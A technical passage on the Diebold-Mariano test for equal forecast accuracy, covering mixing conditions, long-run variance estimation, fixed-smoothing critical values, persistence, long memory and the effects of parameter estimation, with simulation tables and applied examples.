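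### Which forecasts keep the mixing property?

Even if the weather or the market is strongly mixing, the score differences may not be, since they also depend on how the forecasters use past data. Brehmer doubts whether Ibragimov's theorem covers forecasts calculated from the previous m outcomes. It does if the rule is fixed. Suppose d_t is always the same function of the data on days t − m to t. Events that involve d_t up to some day depend only on the data up to that day. Events that involve d_t from k days later depend only on data from k − m days later. So for k > m

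α_d(k) ≤ α_data(k − m),

where the subscripts show which series each coefficient describes. The differences mix as fast as the data do, after a delay of m days. Giacomini and White's theorem also covers forecasts from a finite window of past data, and it does not require stationarity. As McCracken's fixed-window example showed, though, the window has to move forward with the forecasts.

Many forecasting methods have no such cut-off. Exponential smoothing, for example, uses all past outcomes with declining weights. Suppose it rains on half of all days, independently, and each day B moves the forecast halfway towards the latest outcome:

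B_{t+1} = (B_t + Y_t)/2.

In binary notation, B's forecast is a list of all past outcomes, with the latest first. If the last three days were wet, dry and wet, the forecast begins 0.101, which puts it between 0.625 and 0.75. A forecast issued ten years from now will still contain today's weather, at about its 3,650th binary digit. The event that today is wet therefore belongs to both the past and the distant future of the forecasts, so α(k) is 1/4 at every lag and the forecasts are not strongly mixing, even though the weather is independent from day to day.

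This is a case of an example Donald Andrews published in 1984. *A note on strong mixing* (Bandyopadhyay, 2006) sets out the proof for first-order autoregressions, in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus an independent shock. The shocks are either 0 or 1, and ρ is at most one half. If today's value is small, any later value must lie just above one of the finitely many values that the later shocks could produce alone. The later value is then certain to fall in one of these narrow intervals, but Andrews shows that their total probability overall stays below some constant less than 1, however far ahead one looks.

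The example depends on the shocks being discrete. Andrews shows in *First Order Autoregressive Processes and Strong Mixing* that autoregressions with normal, exponential, uniform, Cauchy and many other continuous shocks are strongly mixing. It can be hard to tell which series are strongly mixing. Bandyopadhyay recounts that Chanda published conditions for a wider class of linear series in 1974 and Gorodetskii found a counterexample three years later.

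The DM statistic can still be approximately normal when mixing fails. Compare the smoothing forecaster B with a forecaster A who always gives 0.5. B's expected Brier score is 1/3 and A's is 1/4, so μ = −1/12. The score differences are not strongly mixing either, because each one determines whether the weather changed between any two neighbouring days in the past. But changes long ago have almost no effect on the size of d_t, and the best prediction of d_t − μ from past information shrinks by a factor of four for each day the information ages. Gordin's condition therefore holds, and √n(d̄ − μ) has a normal limit.

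The dependence makes d̄ more precise in this example. After a bad miss, B moves halfway towards the outcome, to near 0.5, so its penalty the next day cannot be large whatever happens. Bad days therefore tend to be followed by better ones, which makes the autocovariances negative. The variance of d_t is 4/45, or 0.089, but its long-run variance is 1/27, or 0.037. A standard error that ignored the autocovariances would be about 55 per cent too large.

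## How is the variance estimated, and what goes wrong in small or persistent samples?

The analyst never knows the long-run variance σ² and has to estimate it from the same n score differences that produced d̄. The raw material is the sample autocovariances

γ̂(k) = (1/n) Σ (d_t − d̄)(d_{t−k} − d̄),

where t runs from k + 1 to n. It might seem natural to put all of them into the formula for σ², but this always gives zero. The deviations from d̄ sum to zero, and squaring that sum shows that

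γ̂(0) + 2[γ̂(1) + … + γ̂(n − 1)] = 0

for any data at all. An estimator therefore has to drop or shrink the autocovariances at long lags.

### Cutting off after h − 1 lags

Diebold and Mariano's estimator for forecasts h periods ahead keeps the first h − 1 autocovariances at full weight and drops the rest:

σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2[γ̂(1) + … + γ̂(h − 1)].

Under the conditional null for horizon h, the variance estimate should include the autocovariances of d_t up to lag h − 1. At horizon 1, the estimate is the sample variance of d_t.

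The variance estimate σ̂² can be negative in a small sample, as it is for the five invented days in the first table of score differences (0.07, 0.16, −0.17, 0.05 and 0.13). Their sample variance γ̂(0) is 0.0135, and the first two autocovariances are −0.0044 and −0.0045. This makes σ̂² 0.0135 for forecasts one day ahead, 0.0046 for two days ahead and −0.0044 for three days ahead. The DM statistic does not exist in the last case because a negative σ̂² has no real square root.

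The estimate of σ² can be negative, even though the true σ², which is the limit of n Var(d̄), cannot. This can happen when the cut-off falls just after some negative autocovariances and just before the positive ones that would offset them. In the example, the autocovariances at lags 3 and 4 are positive.

Diebold and Mariano knew the variance estimate could be negative but expected this to be rare, having simulated forecasts only up to two periods ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) examined longer horizons in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*. They simulated 10,000 records of normally distributed errors from two equally accurate forecasters and scored them by squared error. The table shows how often the variance estimate was negative when the errors were independent over time.

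| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Strong autocorrelation in the errors lowered these rates somewhat, to 37 per cent for 8 forecasts at horizon 6 and 12 per cent for 16 forecasts. Records this short are common in macroeconomics. When Harvey and colleagues matched their simulation to a published exercise with 21 forecasts of euro-area inflation three years ahead, about a third of the estimates were negative. They also cite two published studies with negative estimates, one using 18 forecasts and the other 24.

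### Weighting the lags

The usual way to rule out negative estimates is to let the weights decline gradually. The Newey-West estimator, named after the economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, uses the triangular weights of the *Bartlett kernel*:

σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/M) γ̂(k),

where k runs from 1 to M − 1. The *bandwidth* M is the analyst's choice. (Some authors write the weights as 1 − k/(m + 1), so that m is the number of lags included.) With M = 3, the five days give 0.0045 instead of −0.0044.

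The Newey-West estimate cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares divided by nM. To get the squares, we pad the series of deviations with M − 1 zeros at each end, add up the deviations in every window of M consecutive days, and square each total.

The drawback is that the weights also shrink autocovariances that belong in σ² at full weight. In the rain example where hits and misses come in runs, the long-run variance is 3 times the variance of d_t. Applying the Bartlett weights to the true autocovariances gives a multiple of only

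3 − 4(1 − 0.5^M)/M.

A larger M brings this closer to 3 but adds more autocovariances, each with its own sampling error. For the estimate to converge to σ², M has to grow with n while M/n tends to zero, which still allows many choices of M in any actual sample. The table compares four rules in the R package ForeComp. The last column shows how much of σ² each would include in the example with runs, ignoring sampling error.

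| Rule for M | n = 40 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Share of σ² captured at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded up | 4 | 4 | 7 | 69% |
| 0.75 n^(1/3), rounded up | 3 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| √n, rounded down | 6 | 10 | 31 | 87% |
| 1.3√n, rounded up | 9 | 13 | 42 | 90% |

At 100 days, the first two rules would make the standard error about 17 per cent too small. None of the four rules depends on the forecast horizon h, so an analyst with long-horizon forecasts should also check that M is well above h.

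### Many places and overlapping periods

Some forecasters issue thousands of forecasts at once. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026) compared five models, three of them seismological models and two of them weighted averages of those three. Every day, each model predicts how many earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more will occur in the next seven days in each of 8,993 grid cells covering Italy. The record has 5,514 days, so each model made almost 50 million forecasts.

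Those forecasts provide far less evidence than 50 million independent ones would, because one earthquake sequence affects many neighbouring cells and nearly all cells have no earthquake on nearly all days. Brehmer and colleagues sum each model's scores over all cells for each day, then subtract one model's daily total from another's to get a single series d_t for the DM test. The analyst doesn't have to model how the cells are related, because the variance of the daily total includes every covariance between cells on that day.

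One of their scores is x − y log x, where x is the expected number of earthquakes and y is the actual number. A forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the true mean. The mean daily total score ranged from 2.69 for one of the weighted averages to 3.02 for the worst single model. The best single model scored 2.71, so its d̄ against that weighted average is only 0.02.

The scores are still dependent over time, partly because the forecast periods overlap. Two seven-day windows that start k days apart share 7 − k days, for k up to six, so a single earthquake counts in seven consecutive daily scores. Here h = 7, so the truncated estimator would include six lags.

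The overlap has a large effect. Suppose that two models' forecasts never changed and that earthquake counts were independent from day to day. The score above is linear in y, so d_t would be a constant plus the sum of seven independent daily contributions. Its autocorrelation at lag k would be 1 − k/7, and its long-run variance would be

1 + 2(6/7 + 5/7 + … + 1/7) = 7

times its variance. The 5,514 windows would then be worth about as much as 788 separate weeks. The truncated estimator with six lags would capture all of this, and with so long a record it would hardly ever be negative. The Newey-West estimator with M = 7 also includes six lags, but it would capture only two thirds. With M = 74, from the square-root rule, it would capture 97 per cent. Real earthquakes also cluster, since one often sets off others for weeks, and six lags may not be enough for that.

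### The 1997 correction

Even when it is positive, the truncated estimate is usually too low in a small sample. The average d̄ adapts to the data, so the deviations from it are smaller than the deviations from μ, and any two of them are slightly negatively correlated. If the days are independent with variance v, the covariance between two deviations is −v/n. Adding up the terms of the estimator shows that its expected value is cv, where

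c = [n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n]/n.

In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the DM statistic by √c to correct this bias. The correction is exact when the differences are independent and approximate otherwise. They also replaced the normal critical values with those of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

For the five days and a horizon of 2,

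c = (5 + 1 − 4 + 2/5)/5 = 0.48.

The uncorrected statistic is √5 × 0.048/√0.00457 = 1.59, with a two-sided p-value of 0.11. Multiplying it by √0.48 lowers it to 1.10, and the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.33.

With 40 forecasts at horizon 1, the factor is 0.987, which hardly changes the statistic. With 8 forecasts at horizon 6, c is 0.094, so the truncated estimate is on average less than a tenth of the true variance, and it is unsurprising that it so often falls below zero. The correction can't fix this because it only rescales the statistic, which is undefined when the variance estimate is negative.

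### Critical values that allow for a noisy variance

The normal critical value of 1.96 treats σ̂ as if it were σ. This is justified in the limit if M/n tends to zero, but with 40 forecasts and M = 9 the ratio is 0.225. *Fixed-smoothing asymptotics* takes that ratio at face value. The econometricians Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang derived the distribution of the statistic when M/n stays at a fixed share b as the record grows. In this *fixed-b* limit the variance estimate never settles down. It converges in distribution to σ² times a random variable, which for the Bartlett kernel is

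Q(b) = (2/b)[∫ W̃(r)² dr − ∫ W̃(r)W̃(r + b) dr],

with the first integral from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 1 − b. Here W̃ is a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero, just as the running total of the deviations from d̄ does. The DM statistic converges to a standard normal variable divided by √Q(b). The unknown σ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so one can tabulate the critical values once and for all.

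For a two-sided 5 per cent test, Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, give Kiefer and Vogelsang's approximation

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

The critical value is 2.26 at b = 0.1 and 2.64 at b = 0.225. At b = 1, where M equals the sample size, Q(b) averages only one third and the critical value is 4.81. The test is still valid there because it does not rely on a consistent estimate of σ².

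A second version works with waves instead of lags. For j = 1, 2, …, m, compute

P_j = (1/n){[Σ d_t cos(2πjt/n)]² + [Σ d_t sin(2πjt/n)]²},

which is large if d_t has a strong swing that completes j cycles over the record. The estimate of σ² is the average of P_1 to P_m. It uses slow waves because slow swings in d_t are what make d̄ imprecise, and it cannot be negative. In a long record the 2m sums inside the square brackets, divided by √n, are approximately independent normal variables with mean zero and variance σ²/2. If m stays fixed, the statistic therefore has a Student t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom in the limit. This is the *fixed-m* approach. With m = 3, the two-sided 5 per cent critical value is 2.45.

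Harvey and colleagues tested this version against several simpler ways to handle negative estimates. The methods in the first four rows of the table all use the 1997 test when the truncated estimate is positive and differ in what they do otherwise. All figures are for 16 forecasts at horizon 6 and a two-sided test with a nominal size of 10 per cent. To measure power, Harvey and colleagues made one forecaster's error variance seven times the other's and adjusted the critical values so that each test had the right size.

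| Procedure | Size, independent errors | Size, strongly autocorrelated errors | Power, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| If negative, reject the null | 34.0% | 27.7% | not computed |
| If negative, do not reject | 12.3% | 15.6% | 44.1% |
| If negative, use the sample variance | 14.5% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| If negative, use Bartlett weights | 19.6% | 21.8% | 50.6% |
| Always use Bartlett weights | 22.7% | 31.2% | 67.7% |
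| Always use slow waves, fixed m | 9.2% | 11.8% | 63.2% |

The first row is Diebold and Mariano's own suggestion to treat a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so every negative estimate produces a significant result. Bartlett weights guarantee a positive estimate, but with critical values that largely ignore the estimate's noise, they can give a worse test than a simpler method would. The fixed-m test had nearly the right size and more power than any of the repairs. For forecasts one period ahead, however, Harvey and colleagues recommend the 1997 test. Its size was fine there, negative estimates cannot occur, and with 16 forecasts its power was 82 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the fixed-m test.

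### Do the corrections work for probability forecasts?

These simulations concern point forecasts. In *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022) examined forecasts that give a probability to each of several ranges, or bins. Their simulation has three bins, and the outcome always falls in the middle one. One forecaster wrongly puts some probability on the lower bin and the other on the upper bin. These misplaced probabilities vary over time as moving averages of uniform random shocks, so the dependence lasts for a chosen number of periods. Each forecaster's Brier score, summed over the bins, is twice the square of the misplaced probability, so the expected scores are equal when the two misplaced probabilities follow the same distribution.

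The table shows how often a one-sided 5 per cent test rejected the true null in 10,000 records of 40 periods.

| Variance estimate | Normal critical values, no dependence | Normal, dependence over 3 periods | Fixed-smoothing, no dependence | Fixed-smoothing, dependence over 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, M = 3 | 6.7% | 13.7% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, M = 6 | 7.9% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
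| Bartlett, M = 40 | 20.4% | 23.2% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Slow waves, m = 3 | 7.5% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Slow waves, m = 11 | 6.1% | 16.6% | 5.5% | 15.8% |

σ̂² suffers from both noise and bias. The noise is worst with M = 40, and the new critical values correct for it almost completely. The bias comes from leaving out relevant autocovariances, as with M = 3, or including waves that are too fast, as with m = 11. The critical values hardly correct for this bias, so the analyst still has to choose a large enough M or a small enough m. Making M too large or m too small reduces power, and Coroneo and colleagues recommend √n for M and the cube root of n for m, both rounded down. Their design is rather artificial, since all the randomness is in the forecasts and none in the outcome, but the pattern matches the results for point forecasts.

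They then applied the tests to 80 quarters, from 2000 to 2019, of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects probabilities for ranges of inflation, unemployment and economic growth from about 60 institutions each quarter. One benchmark was the previous quarter's survey for the same horizon. Beating it suggests that the panel had learned something useful in the meantime. Under the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for bins, the one-year-ahead survey forecasts beat this benchmark for all three variables, with DM statistics of 5.42 for unemployment, 2.70 for growth and 2.19 for inflation. Against a normal distribution fitted to past data, the survey forecasts also did clearly better on unemployment (4.95) and growth (2.39), but not on inflation (0.87).

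The choice of critical values mattered most when Coroneo and colleagues split the record into two halves of 40 quarters. From 2000 to 2009, the two-year-ahead inflation forecasts beat a random walk, with a test statistic of 1.85. This exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5 per cent critical value of the normal distribution, but is significant only at the 10 per cent level with fixed-smoothing critical values.

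### When the methods disagree

Shin and Schor's package ForeComp puts these tests side by side. Their example compares the US Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter output growth with a forecast of no change, over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The critical values in the table are for a two-sided 5 per cent test and follow from the package's default settings.

| Test | Statistic | Critical value | Rejects? |
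|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM, h = 1 | 2.79 | 1.96 | yes |
| 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | yes |
| Bartlett, M = 4, normal | 2.24 | 1.96 | yes |
| Bartlett, M = 9, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | no |
| Slow waves, m = 3, fixed-m | 1.98 | 2.45 | no |
| Cosine waves, 4 terms | 1.83 | 2.78 | no |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | no |

The cosine test is closely related to the fixed-m test. Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller's block test splits the record into five equal parts and runs an ordinary t-test on the five averages. The two Bartlett statistics are almost the same, so their opposite results come entirely from the different critical values.

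Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results in such a case, because the standard tests reject too often in short samples. That seems right for size, but it does not show that the survey is no better than a no-change forecast. With M = 6 and m = 3, both fixed-smoothing tests reject at the 10 per cent level. The package can also plot the test result for every bandwidth, with the estimated size distortion and loss of power. Here the fixed-b test rejects at the 5 per cent level only for M = 1, 2 or 3.

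Their simulations follow McCracken's rolling-window design, in which the null is true but dependence can last much longer than h − 1 periods. With 75 forecasts, tests at the 5 per cent level rejected the null at these rates.

| Test | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| 1997 correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, short bandwidth, normal | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
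| Bartlett, long bandwidth, normal | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth, fixed-b | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

Raising the bandwidth M to allow for autocorrelation helps only when the critical values are changed to match. Without that change, it can make matters worse, as the fourth row shows at short horizons. Shin and Schor found no meaningful loss of power once they had adjusted every test to the same size. With 75 forecasts at horizon 1, the fixed-b test detected a difference in 12.7 per cent of records and the original test in 8.6 per cent, so neither was much use.

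### Strongly persistent differences

Fixed-smoothing methods still assume that the dependence fades within the record. In the European survey, the differences between the one-year unemployment forecasts and the fitted normal distribution had an autocorrelation of 0.82 from one quarter to the next. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, analyse what happens as such persistence increases. They let

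d_t − μ = ρ(d_{t−1} − μ) + u_t,

where u_t has only short-lived dependence, and allow ρ to approach 1 as n grows. This is a device for studying a given sample, in which a ρ of 0.98 may be harmless over 10,000 days and disastrous over 50.

In the extreme case, ρ = e^(c/n) with c ≤ 0, so a share e^c of any shock remains after n periods. The average d̄ then does not converge to μ. If the bandwidth M satisfies M/n → 0, the DM statistic diverges whether or not the null is true. If M/n is fixed, the statistic has a limiting distribution that does not depend on μ and has much fatter tails than the fixed-b distribution. In both cases, the test can't distinguish a true null from a false one.

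In the milder case ρ = 1 − a/n^α, with a > 0 and α between 0 and 1. Then σ is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), which grows like n^α. The part of the DM statistic that comes from a real difference is √n μ/σ, so it changes in proportion to

n^(½ − α).

When α is below ½, a longer record helps, but it helps less as α approaches ½. Above ½, the contribution of μ shrinks to zero as the record grows.

The paper's abstract summarizes this as the test having no power and spuriously rejecting the correct null beyond "a certain threshold". The theorems are more specific. "No power" means that the test rejects true and false nulls at the same rate, which may be very high. The threshold depends on the length of the record, so it is not a particular autocorrelation. The test can also lack power without rejecting spuriously. When α is between ½ and 1, the fixed-m type of estimate with few enough waves still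 gives a statistic with a standard normal limit under the null. The test then has the correct size but no power, because it rejects about 5 per cent of the time whatever μ is. Spurious rejections arise when m is too large or M too small for the persistence.

Coroneo and Iacone's simulation shows both failures. The outcome is the sum of a constant, yesterday's value of a persistent signal, and noise. One forecaster uses only the signal, and the other uses only the constant. Coroneo and Iacone set the constant so that μ is either 0 or −1. The table gives rejection rates for a two-sided 5 per cent test with fixed-b critical values and M equal to √n, rounded down.

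| Autocorrelation of the signal | n = 50, μ = 0 | n = 50, μ = −1 | n = 100, μ = 0 | n = 100, μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 48.2% | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.8 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.9 | 22.9% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.99 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

At 0.8 and n = 50, the test rejected a false null less often than a true one. At 0.99, it rejected about 70 per cent of the time whether the null was true or false. Taking M = n reduced the false rejection rate at n = 50 to 54.5 per cent, which is still far too high.

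Power also falls because a more persistent signal in this design has a larger variance, which makes d_t noisier. With μ = −1, the standard deviation of d_t rises from 2.4 to 5.8 as the autocorrelation goes from 0 to 0.8. This increase alone would lower the power at n = 50 to about 23 per cent if the differences were independent. With the autocorrelation included, a test using the true σ would reject about 12 per cent of the time.

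Simple benchmarks often cause this kind of persistence. Coroneo and Iacone forecast euro-area inflation with a model based on the latest inflation rate, and compared its forecasts with a ten-year rolling average over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. Inflation stayed below the rolling average for years, so the benchmark made similar errors quarter after quarter. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the mean squared error was 0.35 for the model and 1.02 for the benchmark, and the autocorrelation of d_t was 0.83. The statistic was 2.84 with M = 2, which is significant at the 5 per cent level, but fell to 1.92 with M = 6, which is not significant even at the 10 per cent level.

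Neither result is reliable, because the first bandwidth is too short for such persistence and the second test has little power. Persistence can therefore make it harder to show that a good forecast beats a bad one than to show that it beats one nearly as good. As a warning, Coroneo and Iacone suggest running a unit root test, which checks whether ρ could equal 1, before using the DM test. With 44 quarters of data, the unit root test has low power too, and a drifting mean can also produce high measured persistence.

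### Long memory

When the score differences have long memory, √n is the wrong multiplier for d̄, and the usual test rejects a true null more and more often as the sample grows. Even with only 50 differences and a memory parameter r of 0.4, a nominal 5 per cent test with a conventional HAC estimate rejected the true null about 65 per cent of the time in Kruse and colleagues' simulations. Fixed-b critical values lowered the rate to about 40 per cent.

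They examine two repairs. The first estimates r and rescales the statistic to

n^(½ − r̂) d̄/√V̂.

The analyst obtains V̂ from the spectral density of d_t at low frequencies. With long memory, this density grows without limit as the frequency λ approaches zero, roughly in proportion to λ^(−2r). The steepness of the rise gives r̂, and its overall level then gives V̂. With 2,000 differences and r = 0.3, the multiplier of d̄ is 2,000^(0.5−0.3) ≈ 4.6 instead of √2,000 ≈ 44.7.

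The second repair keeps √n and the fixed-b variance estimate but changes the critical values. When M/n is fixed, long memory inflates √n d̄ and σ̂ at the same rate, so their ratio still has a limiting distribution. That distribution depends on r as well as on b and the kernel, so the analyst again has to plug in an estimate of r. In simulations with 250 and 2,000 differences, this version controlled the size better than the rescaled statistic, although both tended to reject too often as r increased.

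Both repairs estimate r from the slowest waves, and a short record contains too few of them to do this well. Kruse and colleagues had 4,883 observations of stock market volatility. Coroneo and Iacone consider the approach reasonable for a sample that large but inapplicable to the sample sizes typical of macroeconomic forecasting.

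## What happens when the extra information is worthless or the models are estimated?

If B's extra information is worthless, two ideal forecasters issue the same forecast every day, and the DM statistic is zero divided by zero. The normal approximation therefore fails under the natural null hypothesis for a test of extra information. In practice, A's and B's forecasts will still differ a little because they have to estimate their models, and the statistic then depends entirely on the estimation errors.

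### A limit with no variance

Holzmann and Eulert proposed the DM statistic as a test for extra information. Their null hypothesis is stronger than μ = 0, since it states that the two ideal forecasts are identical. The forecasts that A and B actually issue may depart from the ideal ones, as long as the total effect on the scores over n occasions, divided by √n, tends to zero. Under these conditions their theorem states that

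√n d̄ → N(0, σ²) in distribution,

where σ² is the long-run variance of the score difference between the two *ideal* forecasts. Under the null that difference is zero on every occasion, so σ² = 0 and the limit is the constant zero. The theorem is true but supplies no critical values.

Holzmann and Eulert then divide by a consistent estimate σ̂ and conclude that the ratio has a standard normal limit. That step requires σ to be positive. When σ is zero, the numerator and denominator both shrink to zero, and the theorem's conditions don't determine how their ratio behaves.

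The other half of the result, that the test will detect useful information given a long enough record, still holds if σ̂ stays bounded, because √n d̄ grows without limit when μ is positive. But the theorem does not establish how often the test gives a false positive when there is no useful information.

### One worthless predictor

A regression with a single predictor shows what can happen to the ratio. Let

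Y_t = βx_t + ε_t,

where x_t is a predictor with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε_t is independent normal noise with variance s². Forecaster A ignores x_t and forecasts a normal distribution with mean zero. B forecasts a normal distribution with mean b_t x_t, where b_t is the least-squares estimate of β from all earlier data. Both use the variance s². The logarithmic score is then the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant, so the DM statistic is the same for both scores, and squared error is simpler to work with.

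Suppose β = 0, so that the predictor is worthless. Then b_t consists only of estimation error, and

d_t = 2b_t x_t ε_t − b_t² x_t².

The first term is zero on average. The second is a loss for B, with an expected size of about s²/t when B has t earlier observations. If B starts with R observations and issues n forecasts, these expected losses add up to about s² log(1 + n/R).

The total can be written more exactly. Let W_t = t b_t²/s², which is the *Wald statistic* for testing β = 0 with the first t observations. Then

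(d_1 + … + d_n)/s² ≈ W_{R+n} − W_R − log(1 + n/R).

Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, credit Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann with the general result that such comparisons reduce to combinations of Wald statistics. Each Wald statistic here has mean 1, so they cancel on average, leaving only the logarithm. With n = R, the estimated model has the better average score in about 21 per cent of long records. The share would be half if the statistic were centred on zero.

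This example meets Holzmann and Eulert's conditions. A's forecast is exactly ideal, and B's total loss grows only like log n, far more slowly than √n. Yet the DM statistic is not approximately standard normal. If R stays fixed while n grows, the statistic drifts towards minus infinity, roughly as −½√log(1 + n/R), which is about −1.1 when n is 100 times R. A one-sided test for an advantage of B then rejects too rarely.

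Swapping the roles reverses the sign. If A estimates the needless coefficient and B knows that it is zero, the statistic drifts upwards, and the test will too often indicate extra information when it has detected only the estimation error in A's forecasts.

### When does estimation change the standard error?

In 1996, the econometrician Kenneth West extended Diebold and Mariano's work in *Econometrica*, giving the first general treatment of estimation error. Clark and McCracken (2010) describe his result in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*. West's null hypothesis is that the expected scores would be equal if both forecasters knew the true values of their models' parameters. He lets both R and n grow, with n/R approaching a constant.

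The average score difference is then approximately the average that the true parameters would have produced, plus F times the average estimation error. Here F is the derivative of the expected score difference with respect to the parameter, at its true value. With one parameter, let g_t be the contribution of observation t to the estimation error, so that the error is the average of g_t over the estimation sample. The limiting variance of √n d̄ is

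Ω = S_dd + 2λ₁ F S_dg + λ₂ F² S_gg.

S_dd is the long-run variance of d_t at the true parameters, S_gg is that of g_t, and S_dg is the long-run covariance between them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on n/R and on which data the forecaster uses. If the forecaster estimates the model once, from the first R observations, λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = n/R. If the estimation sample expands, λ₁ = 1 − log(1 + n/R)/(n/R) and λ₂ = 2λ₁.

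Suppose daily demand for electricity is a constant m plus noise ε_t with variance 1. A knows m but always forecasts c too low. B estimates m by averaging past demand and adds c. When B's estimate equals m, the two forecasters have equal expected squared errors, d_t is 4cε_t, and S_dd is 16c². B's forecast is then already too high, and raising the estimate moves it further from m, so F = −2c. The formula gives Ω = 16c²(1 − λ₁ + λ₂/4). The table shows the result for n = R, along with the rejection rate of a two-sided 5 per cent test that uses S_dd instead of Ω.

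| B estimates m from | λ₁ | λ₂ | Ω divided by S_dd | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first R days only | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 8.0% |
| All earlier days | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 3.3% |
| The latest R days | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.6% |

Estimation error can therefore make d̄ more precise. An unusually high outcome shifts that day's score difference in B's favour, but it also raises B's later estimates, which shifts later score differences against B. Without updating, there is no such offset.

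In many comparisons F is zero, so the ordinary standard error works in large samples. This happens when the forecasters estimate their models by minimising the score the analyst uses to compare them, because the derivative of the expected score is zero at its minimum. It also happens under any smooth proper score if both models are correctly specified, since the true distribution minimises the expected score. If a forecaster fits a misspecified model by maximum likelihood and the analyst evaluates it with the CRPS, F may not be zero, and the ordinary standard error can then be wrong unless n is small compared with R.

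### Nested models

West's theory requires Ω to be positive, so it doesn't cover the case where the extra predictor is worthless. When β = 0, A and B would make the same forecasts if both used the true parameters, so S_dd, S_dg and F are all zero, and so is Ω. Ω is also zero whenever one model contains the other and the larger model's additional coefficients are zero.

Todd Clark and Michael McCracken dealt with this case in 2001. They started from the fact that √n d̄ tends to zero but the sum of the d_t does not. Both the sum and the DM statistic have limiting distributions that can be written as integrals of Brownian motion. These distributions depend on n/R, the number of additional predictors and how the forecaster updates the estimates. Tables of critical values exist only for simple cases, such as serially uncorrelated errors with constant variance.

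For other cases, Clark and McCracken describe a bootstrap, which for forecasts one period ahead works as follows.

1. Fit A's model to all the data and keep its fitted values.
2. Fit B's larger model and keep its residuals.
3. Multiply each residual by an independent standard normal number and add it to A's fitted value. This gives an artificial series in which B's additional predictors are worthless by construction.
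4. Repeat the whole forecasting exercise on the artificial series and compute the DM statistic.
5. Do this many times, and reject the null if the real statistic exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

The bootstrap reproduces the downward shift of the statistic, so its critical values are lower than the normal ones. Even a small observed lead for B can then be significant, because a worthless predictor would usually have put B behind.

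### Equal models or equal methods?

Giacomini and White changed the question. They keep the estimation window at a fixed, finite length while the number of forecasts grows, so the estimation error never dies out and becomes part of what the test compares. In the regression example with a rolling window of R observations,

μ ≈ β² − s²/R.

The first term is the gain from using the predictor when β is known, and the second is the loss from estimating β. The two methods are equally accurate when β² is close to s²/R. If s² = 1 and R = 100, β is then about 0.1, and the predictor explains about 1 per cent of the variance of the outcome. With k unrelated predictors, the loss from estimation is about k times as large.

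B's estimation noise keeps d_t varying even when β = 0, so degeneracy is no longer a problem. A worthless predictor now makes μ negative instead of zero. The one-sided null μ ≤ 0 therefore includes both worthless information and real information that is too weak to outweigh the error from estimating its effect. Rejecting the null in favour of B is strong evidence that B's extra data are useful, but failing to reject it does not show that they are worthless.

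Clark and McCracken simulated both situations with equations fitted to US data. Model A predicted the change in inflation from its two latest values, and model B added an index of business activity. Each model used a rolling window of 100 observations. For the two models' forecasts to be equally accurate, the coefficient on the index had to be about 0.12. The rule above, adjusted for the variance of the index, gives 0.1166, close to the 0.1245 they obtained after refining the value by simulation. The table shows how often a one-sided 10 per cent test favoured B.

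| Forecasts scored | Index worthless, normal critical values | Index worthless, bootstrap | Methods equally accurate, normal critical values | Methods equally accurate, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 6.3% | 28.7% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 49.0% |

The rejections in the last row, 49 per cent, are false for someone choosing a forecasting method, because B's forecasts are no better than A's, but correct for someone who wants to know whether the index carries information, because it does. Clark and McCracken also constructed a second bootstrap for the null that the two methods forecast equally well, which rejected in 9 to 11 per cent of these records.

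The choice of critical values also affects power. At a higher coefficient of 0.3, the test detected B's advantage in 97.9 per cent of records with 300 forecasts using the first bootstrap, and in 67.1 per cent using normal critical values.

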